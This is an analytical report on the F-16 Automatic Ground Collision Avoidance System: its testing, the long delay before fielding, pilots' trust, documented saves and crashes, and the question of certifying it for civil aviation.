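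The tool S-TaLiRo found a crash in 7 of its 50 attempts. Breach found one in a single attempt, after 297 simulations, and FalStar found none. If S-TaLiRo's failed attempts all ran to the limit, it needed nearly 13,800 simulations to find seven crashes, even though it was searching for them.

A single crash proves that the simulated recovery does not keep the aircraft safe over that whole range. FalStar found no crashes, which does not prove the recovery safe but would have looked reassuring if nobody had run the other tools. This is a good reason not to rely on a few hundred simulations. A crash in the benchmark is not evidence of a flaw in Auto GCAS, because the benchmark starts the recovery from a given state, possibly too late, whereas the real system also decides when to start it.

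The problem is still in use. The *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) sets the starting dive at 63 to 72 degrees, so success rates from the two years aren't comparable. In *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, Dawson and Fan (2023) found that the benchmark's own recovery controller could not keep the aircraft safe over the range of starting conditions they wanted. They optimised a small neural network for the task instead, alternating between searching for failures and adjusting the design to fix them. They judged designs against 100,000 randomly chosen conditions, far more than any flight programme could test, but passing them all would not prove a design safe in every condition.

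Singletary and colleagues prove a safety result for a related design. They start with a small set of states that a backup manoeuvre never leaves, such as level flight within the altitude limits. They then add every state from which the manoeuvre reaches that set within a fixed time without breaking a limit on the way. They prove that the manoeuvre can keep the aircraft inside this larger set indefinitely, because if the manoeuvre works now, the rest of it will still work a moment after the aircraft starts flying it.

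Auto GCAS relies on much the same idea when it checks whether a recovery would clear the terrain. But the theorem applies to a mathematical model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that such guarantees no longer hold when the real system departs significantly from its model. An engineer with the proof would still need flight tests to measure how closely the model matches the aircraft, the terrain and the autopilot.

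## From prototype to fleet: money, hardware and pilots' trust

In 1998, test pilots flew a version of Auto GCAS that could recover an F-16 across its whole flight envelope and did not intervene when they flew low on purpose. Squadrons did not get the system until September 2014. Accounts of the delay mention limited data storage, analogue flight computers, distrust of automation and the lack of anyone with a budget for it. These obstacles held up different aircraft at different times, and the lack of a budget probably caused the longest delay.

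### Thirty years in dates

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reconstructs the history from published records and from surveys and interviews with Auto GCAS engineers. All the dates below except the last come from that paper.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Work starts on the AFTI/F-16. The first version finds the ground with a radar altimeter and covers only some flight conditions |
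| 1990–92 | The team adds a stored terrain map |
| 1992–97 | The Air Force Safety Center has the team help investigate F-16 crashes |
| 1996 | The Air Force's money for the work runs out, and the team looks for partners abroad |
| 1997 | With Sweden on board, test pilots establish the 1.5-second nuisance limit |
| 1998 | The first programme devoted to Auto GCAS flies a full version |
| 2000–01 | The team demonstrates it to a Pentagon test office and to Air Combat Command, which runs the fighter squadrons |
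| May 2003 | The Secretary of Defense orders all the services to halve their mishaps |
| 2005–06 | The Defense Safety Oversight Council, a Pentagon body, produces a business case |
| 2006–07 | The council puts up $2.5 million to start ACAT/FRRP |
| 2008–10 | ACAT/FRRP completes the research and the flight tests |
| 2011–14 | Engineers build the system into the production F-16 |
| September 2014 | The Air Force begins installing it on Block 40 and 50 aircraft |

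Amy Burns told Air Force Magazine that serious work on an operational system began in early 2007, so that work took about seven and a half years. If it had started straight after the 1998 tests and gone at the same pace, the first squadrons would have had the system in about 2006. Engineering therefore took up roughly half of the sixteen-year gap, and the other half passed before serious work began.

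The delay led to deaths and lost aircraft. By Fabara's count, the US Air Force flew 34 F-16s into the ground between 1992 and 2004, or about 2.6 a year. Eight years at that rate comes to about 20 aircraft. An earlier start wouldn't have saved all of them, since some were older F-16s that couldn't run the software. But crashes continued during development. In a 2009 briefing to NASA, Skoog counted seven preventable crashes and five deaths since ACAT/FRRP had begun.

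### Could the aircraft run it?

The system compares the aircraft's path with a terrain map that has to be stored on board. With one height every 90 m and two bytes per height, a million square kilometres of terrain takes up about 250 megabytes. That is trivial now, but it would have been a lot for a fighter's computers in the 1990s. The test aircraft needed only the terrain around its test areas, but a squadron needs much more because it may deploy almost anywhere.

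The ACAT/FRRP design put the terrain data on an "advanced data transfer cartridge" and the collision avoidance algorithms in the matching data transfer unit, which suggests that the older equipment lacked the capacity. NASA also worked from 2008 to 2011 on encoding terrain more compactly so that the F-22 could use Auto GCAS, though the F-22 programme later chose an altitude floor that needs no map.

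The quality of the maps was probably a bigger problem than their size. Until the space shuttle's survey in 2000, the military's terrain data was unreliable, and the 1998 system could detect a bad map but not correct it. If the Air Force had fielded it in 1999, it would have worked well over the American desert and might have spent much of its time on standby elsewhere. This is a good technical reason to have waited until the early 2000s, but it doesn't explain the delay after that.

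Analogue flight computers explain even less of the original delay, because only F-16s older than the Block 40 had them. The older jets may have weakened the early case for the system, because software that works on only part of a fleet saves fewer aircraft. But their main effect was to make the Air National Guard and the Air Force Reserve wait longer than everyone else.

### Nobody's budget

According to Niedober and colleagues, the AFTI/F-16 programme used Auto GCAS to support its other tests between 1985 and 1997 and never treated it as a primary area of research. A support system has no one to argue for it when budgets shrink. It is also hard to justify financially, because the office that manages an aircraft pays for the new software and flight tests, but nobody is reimbursed for the crashes the system prevents.

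The laboratory could develop the technology but not make anyone buy it. Burns said that when her team finished a later version, which avoids other aircraft as well as the ground, it would be up to each programme office to adopt it "if they're interested".

Attitudes to safety spending made this worse. For *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues interviewed test pilots who had flown Auto GCAS and learned that combat systems often got money ahead of safety systems. Some decision makers still believed that good pilots don't crash, a view summed up in the interviews as "CFIT weeds out the weak". The accident record doesn't support this. Even a skilled pilot can faint in a 9 g turn, and disorientation has killed experienced pilots. But anyone who believes that good pilots don't crash will see no reason to pay for Auto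 GCAS, so its advocates began presenting it as a way to improve combat capability as well as safety.

Ordinary pilots objected too. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from an Australian society of air safety investigators (ASASI), describes "fierce resistance from the pilot community". Distrust and lack of money are hard to separate as causes because the officers who set priorities for fighters are often fighter pilots.

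The order of events suggests that lack of money delayed the system more than pilots' distrust did. The 1997 tests had addressed the pilots' main complaint, that such systems act too early. Air Combat Command had seen the result demonstrated by 2001, but no production programme followed. The Secretary of Defense then set a target for reducing mishaps, and within four years there was a funded project. Nothing in the record suggests that pilots had changed their minds in the meantime.

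Sources disagree about the target. Niedober and colleagues report that the May 2003 memo required a 50 percent cut, while Burns remembers a goal of "up to 75 percent", perhaps from a later, tougher order. Either target required the services to reduce mishaps substantially and quickly. According to Burns, the two leading causes of aviation mishaps were flying into the ground and colliding with other aircraft.

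Pete Mapes, the Air Force physician who had reviewed the mishap records, wrote the resulting business case in 2006. It confirmed that warnings had not reduced the rate of ground collisions, and concluded that fighters could meet the target only with Auto GCAS. The system therefore became part of complying with an order, and the safety council's $2.5 million got it started.

### What the forecasts promised

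Skoog's 2009 briefing set out the expected savings:

| | Lives | Aircraft | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force (F-16, F-22, F-35) | 62 | 81 | $3.7 billion |
| Air Force and Navy (the same types plus the F/A-18) | 247 | 283 | $12.7 billion |

The briefing also claimed a return of 23 to 1, but it doesn't state the cost behind that ratio or the number of years it covers. The ratio implies spending of about $160 million if it refers to the Air Force alone, or about $550 million if it refers to both services.

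The Air Force line works out to about $46 million per aircraft, a plausible average for a mix of F-16s and more expensive jets. The money therefore probably represents mainly the aircraft themselves. FlightGlobal's *Savings in aircraft losses swing the argument in favour of auto-GCAS* also credits the potential savings in aircraft with persuading the Pentagon, which had been slow to adopt the technology.

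Forecasts like these depend on the assumptions that pilots will keep crashing at the old rate and that the system will prevent nearly all the crashes it was built to prevent. Both could be badly wrong without changing the decision to buy the system. If the true savings were a fifth of the forecast, each dollar spent would still return more than four. The weakness of the estimate matters more for predicting how many lives the system will save than for deciding whether to buy it.

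Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* quotes a more modest estimate from the F-35's managers, that Auto GCAS will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of a fleet of more than 3,200 aircraft. If each aircraft flies 6,000 hours, the fleet would have one such collision every 740,000 hours without the system, about a third of the rate that Lippert gives for F/A-18s with a terrain warning. Either the F-35 office expected its pilots to fly into the ground much less often than earlier pilots had, or it was being cautious.

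### What won over the test pilots

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so buying it did not guarantee that they would use it. The Air Force therefore paid for research on pilots' trust, starting before the system entered service.

For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues surveyed 15 experimental test pilots online, then interviewed each for 20 to 60 minutes and looked for themes in the transcripts. Koltai and colleagues seem to have studied the same group, who were 28 to 65 years old and had a median of two and a half years' experience with the system.

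Freedom from false alarms mattered most to these pilots. Once they were satisfied that the system wouldn't interfere, they became much more willing to accept it. This fits the designers' decision to rank non-interference above preventing collisions. One engineer, asked to mark on a graph how far pilots trusted the system, marked two points, one for trust that it would save the aircraft and another for trust that it wouldn't get in the way. Pilots also liked seeing the system work in flight, and the roll and 5 g pull-up felt familiar because they train to recover the same way. The chevrons on the head-up display helped by showing when a recovery was coming.

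Most of the test pilots were also comfortable with a high level of automation. On a ten-level scale, where ten means the computer does everything and tells the human only if it decides to, 65 percent picked level seven as the highest they would accept. At that level the computer does the whole job and must tell the human what it did. Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers the same question, and 80 percent also chose level seven.

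Pilots prize being in control, but the alternative to automatic recovery was a warning, and they already had experience with warnings. A warning that comes early enough to be useful always annoys them. Niedober and colleagues point out that an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to reliably begin a proper recovery, but anything that happens more than 1.5 seconds before the last safe moment feels like a nuisance.

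Rumors and confusion also reduced trust. The interviewers heard gossip that cited a crash as evidence that Auto GCAS didn't work, but the aircraft that crashed didn't have the system. Some pilots thought they had flown with Auto GCAS but had used another system with a similar name. Test pilots also said they would trust a fellow pilot's recommendation of a new technology more than a manager's or an engineer's.

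Several pilots said that Auto GCAS would be good for other pilots but that they didn't need it themselves. Koltai and colleagues worry that pilots with this attitude may leave the system off. The attitude also shows that a pilot can think well of a safety system without feeling at risk.

They also theorized that younger pilots, the "Nintendo" generation, would accept the system more easily than older ones, and that pilots from cultures that value conformity might rely on it too heavily. There is very little evidence for the second theory, because everyone in the sample was born in the United States.

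Koltai and colleagues also asked the pilots to plot their trust against the system's capability, before and after they got to know it. The 11 who did so trusted it too little at first and ended just below the line where trust matches capability. The engineers' graphs looked similar. Both groups called this healthy scepticism, which is probably the right attitude for people whose job is to find faults.

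However, the graphs don't show that anyone's trust was correct. Each person estimated both the system's capability and their own trust in it, so a point near the line shows only that the two estimates agree. Some of those estimates were probably based on a misunderstanding. The engineers said they trusted the system because tests had shown that it would prevent 98 percent of collisions, and Lyons and colleagues describe the same figure as the system's reliability. According to Skoog, the figure was the share of past accidents that the system would have prevented.

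These people had also spent years working on Auto GCAS. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the answers too favourable, and that pilots new to the system might react differently.

### What squadron pilots said

According to *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015), the Air Force planned a four-year follow-up field study, with visits to squadrons at bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea, and sent out a large survey in April 2015.

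*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year of interviews with operational F-16 pilots. The pilots generally received the system well and trusted it to an appropriate degree. They trusted it more when they heard it had saved lives, but stayed sceptical much as the test pilots had. When something went wrong, they tended to blame the hardware, which presumably let them keep trusting the design.

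Pilots said that an activation didn't hurt their reputation, which surprised the interviewers. Some people in the pilots' culture think good pilots don't crash, so a recorded rescue could have looked like proof of incompetence, and pilots might have switched the system off to avoid embarrassment. The interviews suggest that this didn't happen, at least in the first year. It may have helped that the system also saves pilots who faint, so an activation doesn't always mean the pilot made a mistake.

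*Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* has the largest sample, from a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots, probably the one from April 2015. According to this model, people adopt a technology if they expect it to be useful and easy to use. Unlike a dozen interviews, a survey this large can show which attitudes are correlated across the pilot community. But the pilots answered it shortly after the system arrived, when most could have had little or no experience of an activation.

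### Did pilots take more risks?

Auto GCAS works as intended only if pilots keep flying as they did before. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who believes the system will always step in may fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. The system's advocates had made such use more tempting by promoting it as a combat improvement.

Some evidence of this comes from the test pilots. Three of the 15 told Koltai and colleagues that having Auto GCAS would change how they flew, and one said he had flown lower, and more comfortably, because of it.

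The chevrons caused the most argument. They give an alert pilot a chance to recover before the computer does, but they also show exactly how close the aircraft is to the limit, so a pilot could use them as a gauge for flying lower. Pilots who test systems during development mostly wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who test whether a system is ready for squadrons mostly wanted them on. The same worry came up again in service, where Ho and colleagues found that the chevrons could change how pilots flew on operations.

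None of these studies shows that squadron pilots took more risks, and none was designed to find out. They recorded what pilots said rather than how low they flew. Koltai and colleagues proposed an experiment in which some pilots would fly a simulator with the chevrons and others without, and researchers would compare their altitudes with how they had flown before. Flight recordings from before and after 2014 would be better evidence, if the Air Force kept enough of them.

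A modest increase in boldness wouldn't cancel the benefit. If the system prevented nine out of ten ground collisions, pilots would have to get into ten times as many potential collisions for the same number of aircraft to hit the ground. The greater danger is that a pilot who has become used to flying lower may keep doing so when the system is in standby, or after moving to an aircraft that doesn't have it.

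### Older F-16s and the F-35

The older F-16s needed a new motherboard as well as the digital processor cards. Installing this hardware took more effort than a software update, but the cards also let the Air Force add other automatic functions later. By the time Lockheed Martin reported that more than 600 Block 40 and 50 aircraft had Auto GCAS, testing on the Air National Guard's Block 30 jets had finished. The company expected to field the system on those jets in 2020, about six years after the first squadrons got it.

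Work on the F-35 went faster than planned. Burns had expected the aircraft to receive Auto GCAS in about 2024, but Lockheed Martin and the F-35 office completed flight testing in 2018 and planned to begin fielding in June 2019. Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that the company said this was seven years early. That would put the original date in 2026, so either the plan had slipped since Burns described it or the company was using a different milestone.

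Lockheed Martin credited feasibility studies with the Air Force Research Laboratory and a decision to deliver new F-35 software in smaller, more frequent steps. The F-35 also started with most of the difficult questions settled. A person familiar with the programme told Host that its Auto GCAS is essentially the F-16's, tailored to the F-35's software. ACAT/FRRP had aimed for this from the start, with a modular design that different aircraft could share. A single office was in charge of the whole F-35, and by 2018 it could cite pilots the system had already saved instead of relying on a forecast.

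### The Navy comes last

In the briefing's figures, adding the Navy accounted for 185 of the 247 lives and 202 of the 283 aircraft saved in the 2009 forecast. The Navy had about three quarters of the expected benefit but was the last service to act, so a good business case was evidently not enough.

A likely reason is that the Navy's F/A-18 already had a terrain warning system, which did so well in its first four years that replacing it would have been hard to justify. That early success also suggests that the forecast may have credited Auto GCAS with preventing crashes that better warnings would have prevented. The warning system's effect faded, though, and in its budget request for 2026 the Navy wrote that the automatic system "could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps over the past two decades".

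The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reports that the Navy wants a new version of the aircraft's terrain warning software that can command a recovery. The Navy also wants to redesign the digital map computer, which runs the software, and the flight control computer. The F/A-18 has therefore long had much of the monitor that Auto GCAS needs, but the existing software cannot command a recovery.

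On 10 November 2025 the Navy published a notice asking which companies could provide automatic ground collision avoidance for the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet and the EA-18G Growler, its electronic warfare version. The House's version of that year's defence bill also required a plan for buying the system by March 2026. *Navy and Marines Corps Set to Install Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a summary from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, reports that the Marine Corps and Canada would fit the system to their older Hornets, and that Australia would fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers. Both projects passed major milestones that November.

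The Navy then gave the map computer work to L3Harris Technologies without a competition, according to the Naval Air Warfare Center's award notice. The team integrating the system won a U.S. Navy aviation award in 2026. That September, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the Navy would begin installing the system on Super Hornets and Growlers.

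Boeing plans to stop building Super Hornets in 2027, but the aircraft have many years left. Trevithick (2026), in *New Facilities To Pump Out Upgraded F/A-18E/F Super Hornets Eyed By Navy*, reports that the Navy has about 550 and is extending the life of most or all of them from 6,000 to 10,000 flight hours, in work that will last into the mid-2030s. If every aircraft flew its extra 4,000 hours, the fleet would add 2.2 million hours, and about nine aircraft would hit the ground at the rate Lippert gives for F/A-18s with the terrain warning.

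## The service record: saves, losses and what they prove

The Aviationist reports that by 2022 the US Air Force had credited automatic recoveries with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Each save depends on a judgement about what the pilot would have done without the system. Enough detail is public to check that judgement for two of the saves.

### A strafing attack in November 2014

The first save came about two months after squadrons began receiving Auto GCAS. An F-16 pilot was strafing a target from a steep dive and didn't pull out in time, so the system took over.

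Air Force Magazine gives two heights for the recovery. Amy Burns of the Air Force Research Laboratory said the aircraft recovered just over 500 feet above the ground. The article later puts the recovery at 1,680 feet, roughly 1,300 feet higher than it would have been without the pilot's 7 g pull, which implies that the system alone would have levelled off at about 380 feet. The lowest point of the flight was probably 1,680 feet, since that figure comes with details of the pilot's pull. Burns may have been giving a rough figure for the automatic recovery alone.

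The 1,300-foot difference suggests an extreme dive. By the arc formula, pulling 7 g instead of 5 saves only about 230 feet of altitude in a 30-degree dive at 490 knots. Saving 1,300 feet would take something like a 60-degree dive at 590 knots, in which the aircraft loses about 870 feet a second.

If the dive was that steep, the pilot could have started the same 7 g pull nearly two seconds later and still missed the ground. He was awake and pulled harder than the computer does, so the magazine's description of the system as acting too late for a pilot to recover unaided would not apply to him. Auto GCAS saved his life only if he would otherwise have stayed fixed on the target for those two seconds. Pilots have died that way, so the system probably did save him, but nobody can be sure.

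### The student over Arizona

The case of the student who fainted over Arizona on 5 May 2016 is stronger. According to commonly quoted figures, his F-16 was near 8,760 feet, at 652 knots and about 55 degrees nose-down, when Auto GCAS took over. This fits the account by Hobbs and colleagues, who place the takeover at the instructor's third radio call, at 9,000 feet. Airman Magazine puts the bottom of the dive at just under 4,400 feet, so the recovery took about 4,400 feet of altitude.

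The arc formula predicts about 4,000 feet for the pull-up and another 900 feet for one second of rolling and building up g. The total is about 12 percent too high. About 200 feet of the error comes from assuming a constant 4 g pull. The rest is probably because the student woke and added some g, and because the autopilot can start pulling before it finishes rolling.

Airman Magazine also reports that the student was less than four seconds from death. The aircraft was losing about 900 feet per second, so four more seconds of diving would have taken it to about 5,200 feet, still above the point where it actually levelled off. Hobbs and colleagues put that point less than 3,000 feet above the ground, so the ground was at about 1,400 feet or higher and impact was up to eight seconds away. The magazine's figure makes more sense as the time available to react, because a delay of 3.3 seconds would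 have used up the last 3,000 feet.

Even a margin of two or three seconds would be long enough for pilots to regard the recovery as a nuisance, since their threshold is 1.5 seconds. The 3,000 feet is an upper limit, so the real margin may have been smaller. The system may also have been clearing higher ground nearby, or a minimum height the pilot had set.

That margin gave the student some chance of saving himself. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit quotes his account of waking to the word "recover". He was confused for about a second, saw the ground coming up fast and pulled, but by then the system had already acted. If he woke at the third radio call, he might have started his own recovery a second or two after the computer did, when there may still have been room to pull up. Without the system, he would have been barely conscious and in an aircraft that had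 not already been rolled upright. A crash was likely, though not quite the certainty that popular accounts describe.

### Counting the saves

The Air Force, the laboratory that developed the system and the company that builds the aircraft have all published totals. One of the more recent totals appears on an undated Air Force Research Laboratory web page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

| Date of count | Credited to the system | Published by |
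|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 2 pilots | Air Force Magazine |
| August 2016 | 4 pilots | Thuloweit |
| July 2020 | 10 aircraft, 11 pilots | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Undated | 11 aircraft, 12 pilots | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Undated | 12 F-16s, 13 pilots | Lockheed Martin |
| 2022 | 12 F-16s, 3 F-22s | The Aviationist |

The totals differ mainly because they date from different years. Each count that gives both aircraft and pilots has one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one of the saved F-16s was carrying two pilots. Lockheed Martin's page still refers to June 2019 as a future date, yet its total is higher than the laboratory's for July 2020. The company probably updated the total without revising the rest of the page.

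The 2022 total also includes three saves by the F-22, which uses a preset altitude floor instead of a terrain map. These saves support the idea of automatic recovery, but they are not evidence of how well the F-16 software interprets terrain data.

The public F-16 total is probably out of date. The Aviationist was still using the 2022 figure in November 2025. Between August 2016 and July 2020 the total rose by six, or about 1.5 a year. If that pace continued, the true total would have been about 17 by late 2025.

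None of these announcements defines a save or names the people who confirm one. One kind of evidence is the head-up display recording, which in the Arizona case established whether the pilot or the system had recovered the aircraft. Pilots' accounts also help. The second pilot saved, who had been on a training flight over the Mediterranean, wrote to the laboratory that the system "worked as advertised".

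The laboratory and Lockheed Martin both benefit from a high total, so a published standard for counting saves would make the figure more convincing. The F-16 carries a data recorder that lets accident investigators reconstruct speed, height, dive angle and stick movements second by second. Engineers could use the same data to calculate how long each saved pilot still had to start a 9 g recovery. The case for counting a save would be doubtful at three seconds and very strong at half a second.

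### Crashes since 2014

Some of the F-16s that crashed in this period did not have the system, including those flown by two disoriented pilots who died in late 2014. One crashed in the Gulf of Mexico after losing sight of the aircraft he was following, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spatial Disorientation Led to Fatal F-16 Crash*.

The pilot saved over the Mediterranean had known both men and wrote that Auto GCAS might have prevented both crashes. That is plausible for the Gulf crash. The other crash happened on approach to landing, and if the gear was already down, the system would have been on standby.

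The most informative loss is that of a pilot in the Thunderbirds, the U.S. Air Force's display team, who was practising a show in Nevada on 4 April 2018. He flew upside down for about 22 seconds under negative g, which forces blood towards the head. The body responds by slowing the heart and widening the blood vessels, which leaves a pilot less able to withstand positive g. He then pulled into a descending half loop, reached 8.56 g within about five seconds and fainted. The timeline below comes from the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, except for the time in the second row, which is calculated from the rate of descent.

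| Time before impact | Height above ground | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 3,510 feet | The pilot stopped flying, with the nose 68 degrees down |
| About 4 seconds | 2,300 feet | The aircraft passed the last height for a safe recovery under F-16 procedures |
| 1 second | 406 feet | The pilot began to come round and pulled back on the stick |
| 0 | 0 | The aircraft hit the ground with the stick fully back |

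The arc formula gives roughly 2,900 feet for a 5 g recovery from that dive. A working Auto GCAS would therefore have had about one second to act after he fainted, and it should have been able to save him, but only narrowly.

The board's report never mentions Auto GCAS. Aviation Safety Network lists the aircraft as a Block 52, which is a Block 50 with a different engine, so it was in the part of the fleet that the Air Force had been equipping with the system since 2014. The board found that the flight controls, hydraulics and electrical system were working. These facts don't establish whether the aircraft had Auto GCAS, whether the pilot had switched it on, or whether the system had valid data.

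A display team has reasons to fly without the system. In a normal performance of the same half loop, the aircraft probably comes within about a second of an automatic recovery, a margin too small for the 1997 test pilots to have considered the system nuisance-free. Earlier in the routine, the Thunderbirds cross paths about 300 feet above the ground. They also fly in close formation, where an unexpected roll could hit another aircraft. If they did fly without the system for these reasons, the pilot's death shows that protection can be missing during some of the most dangerous flying, but it is not evidence of whether the recovery works.

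Other losses are harder to classify. An F-16 pilot died at Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina on 30 June 2020, after returning early from a night training flight (Air Combat Command, *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash at Shaw AFB*). If the landing gear was down, Auto GCAS would have been on standby there too. An F-16 that crashed in South Korea in 2023 had partially lost power (Cohen, 2024, *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*). A power failure could deprive the system of the data it needs or leave the aircraft unable to fly a recovery.

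F-16s also crash for reasons unrelated to the pilot's awareness of the ground. *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting* (Greet, 2026) describes a loss in September 2026 in which radio traffic pointed to a bird strike. Pilots also ejected from a Thunderbirds jet in December 2025 (U.S. Air Force, 2025, *Thunderbirds aircraft incident*) and from an aircraft at a German base in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *F-16 Accident At Spangdahlem Injures Pilot*). A pilot who ejects is conscious and usually knows that the aircraft is in trouble, so these are probably not Auto GCAS failures.

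The Air Force could settle most of this by publishing the status of Auto GCAS in every fatal F-16 crash since 2014, including the one in Michigan in December 2020. Investigators would need to record whether the aircraft had the system, whether the system was on, and whether it was in standby when the pilot needed it.

Without those records, nobody can work out how often the system succeeds. If it has 12 genuine saves, one failure would mean a success rate of 92 percent, and three would mean 80 percent. Even with no failures, 12 saves would show only that the true rate is at least about 78 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. The service record is therefore too small to confirm the laboratory's statement that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these deaths, and that figure still rests on the older study of past accidents.

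### Unwanted activations

Harm from the system gets much less publicity than its saves. Airman Magazine reports 1,670 automatic recoveries "without a single failure" in the flight tests that ended in 2010, but Thuloweit mentions that in August 2016 the test squadron at Edwards was trying out fixes for Auto GCAS problems found in the field. He doesn't describe the problems, so they could be anything from unneeded pull-ups to software that went into standby too readily.

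Air Force Magazine notes that even a correct recovery could cause a mid-air collision if the aircraft pulls up into another's path. The laboratory developed a combined system that avoids both the ground and other aircraft, and completed a successful flight test programme in 2017. At the time of the laboratory's announcement about the July 2020 total, the combined system still lacked an encrypted data link fast enough for operational use. The F-16's ground system therefore went into service without a way to coordinate its recoveries with nearby aircraft.

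Service provides much better evidence than testing about crashes that the system causes, the worst kind of harm. The Thunderbirds aircraft had flown 6,661 hours by 2018, and its serial number dates it to 1991, so it averaged about 250 hours a year. At that rate, 600 equipped F-16s would fly 150,000 hours a year, or 900,000 hours from 2016 to the end of 2021. If Auto GCAS caused no crashes in that time, then with 95 percent confidence it causes fewer than about one every 300,000 hours.

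This figure, unlike the one from the test flights, is good enough to compare with the number of crashes the system prevents. It relies on investigators recognising a crash caused by Auto GCAS, which could be difficult if a faulty recovery flew the aircraft into the ground and destroyed the evidence.

### Would the pilots have crashed anyway?

The best reason to believe that most of the saves were real is that the system acts so late. In the 30-degree dive described earlier, even an alert pilot pulling 9 g would have only 1 to 1.6 seconds left when the computer acted. Niedober and colleagues think a pilot needs two seconds, so a pilot who has done nothing by the time the computer acts will usually be too late.

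How sure anyone can be that a save prevented a crash depends on why the pilot wasn't reacting. An unconscious pilot will almost certainly crash unless they wake very quickly. The board that investigated the Thunderbirds crash put complete unconsciousness at 2 to 38 seconds, followed by 2 to 97 seconds of confusion, so a few pilots might recover in time. According to the Air Force, disorientation is the most common reason pilots needed saving, and disoriented pilots often never notice their mistake. Saves of pilots fixed on a target are the most doubtful, because a glance at the altimeter or a colleague's shout could have been enough to prevent a crash.

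These doubts lower the count of saves but don't change the overall result. Even if a quarter of the 12 F-16 pilots would have recovered on their own, the system saved the other nine aircraft.

The published tallies have a bigger gap, because they give no flight hours and no count of activations that nobody credited as saves. Twelve saves in 20 activations would mean the system almost never interferes needlessly, while 12 in 2,000 would mean pilots have been putting up with a great deal of needless interference. Pete Mapes, the physician who made the original case for Auto GCAS, found the same defect in the earlier study he inherited in 2003. He complained that it had no "denominators", and he had to collect the flying hours himself.

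### Ground collisions before and after

The rate of saves can be checked against the earlier rate of crashes. Between 1992 and 2004, the Air Force lost about 2.6 F-16s a year in crashes into the ground. If that fleet was about twice the size of the 600 aircraft that later had Auto GCAS, those 600 should have had about 1.3 such crashes a year without the system. Between 2016 and 2020, they had about 1.5 saves a year.

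This match is reassuring, because if the Air Force were counting every close call as a save, the save rate would probably be several times the old crash rate. It also gives no sign that pilots had become much more reckless with Auto GCAS on board. But the six saves in that period are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.3 a year, so moderate overcounting or extra risk-taking could go unnoticed.

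A rate of 1.5 saves a year works out to about one every 100,000 flight hours, roughly twice the rate at which the Navy's F/A-18s have hit the ground over their whole service. The comparison is loose because the aircraft and their missions differ, but it is consistent with some of the saves not being true rescues.

The number of ground collisions that still happen would be stronger evidence, because counting them doesn't require guessing what a particular pilot would have done. At the old rate, 600 aircraft would have suffered about eight ground collisions in six years. The chance of two or fewer at that rate would be under 2 percent, so if the equipped fleet really had so few, something had made it much safer.

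Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot at the Air Force Research Laboratory, says the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions for Block 40 and 50 F-16s. The laboratory includes fainting among the causes of such collisions, so by its definition the 2018 Thunderbirds crash belongs in the total unless the aircraft lacked a working system. One such loss would still be far fewer than eight. But Price's statement didn't include the number of crashes or flight hours, which readers need to test it.

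A fair comparison would also have to allow for other changes after 2014, such as different missions and better training. The older Block 30 aircraft could help with this. They were not due to get Auto GCAS until 2020, so for about six years the Air Force flew F-16s both with and without it. If ground collisions fell only in the equipped aircraft, Auto GCAS would be the obvious explanation. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, since the Guard and Reserve flew most of the older jets and their pilots may have had more experience.

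### Against the forecasts

In 2016 the Air Force expected Auto GCAS to save 10 lives, 14 aircraft and more than $530 million over the F-16's remaining service life, according to Airman Magazine. By 2022, with the F-16 still in service, the official count had passed the forecast for lives and nearly reached the one for aircraft.

The count of lives saved is somewhat inflated because it assumes everyone on board would have died. Before Auto GCAS, ground collisions destroyed 87 F-16s and killed 69 people, so some of the crews survived. At that ratio, 12 crashes would have killed nine or ten people rather than 13. By that estimate, the system saved about as many lives in eight years as were forecast for the F-16's whole remaining career. The financial forecast implies a value of about $38 million per aircraft, so the 12 saved F-16s would be worth roughly $450 million.

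The forecasts for the wider fleet are much harder to judge. Skoog's 2009 briefing valued the savings for the F-16, F-22 and F-35 at $3.7 billion, while Airman Magazine suggests they may exceed $18 billion for the same three types. Most of that money depends on the F-35, which first received the system in 2019 and had no saves in the 2022 tally. The F-35 office expected the system to prevent few collisions, so the lack of saves is unsurprising.

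## Certifying a safety system that can itself cause harm

The US Air Force could put Auto GCAS on its own fighters once it judged the risk worth taking. A company that wants to sell such a system to private pilots must first get approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and must estimate in advance how many crashes the system might cause and how many it would prevent.

Hook and colleagues cite research suggesting that ground collision avoidance could prevent up to 26.2 percent of fatal accidents in American general aviation (roughly all civil flying outside the airlines and charter companies) and save about 110 lives a year. General aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in the 2019 fiscal year, and the FAA wants to reduce that to 0.89 by 2028. If the technology did prevent 26.2 percent of these accidents, protecting a little over a third of the hours flown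 would meet the FAA's target.

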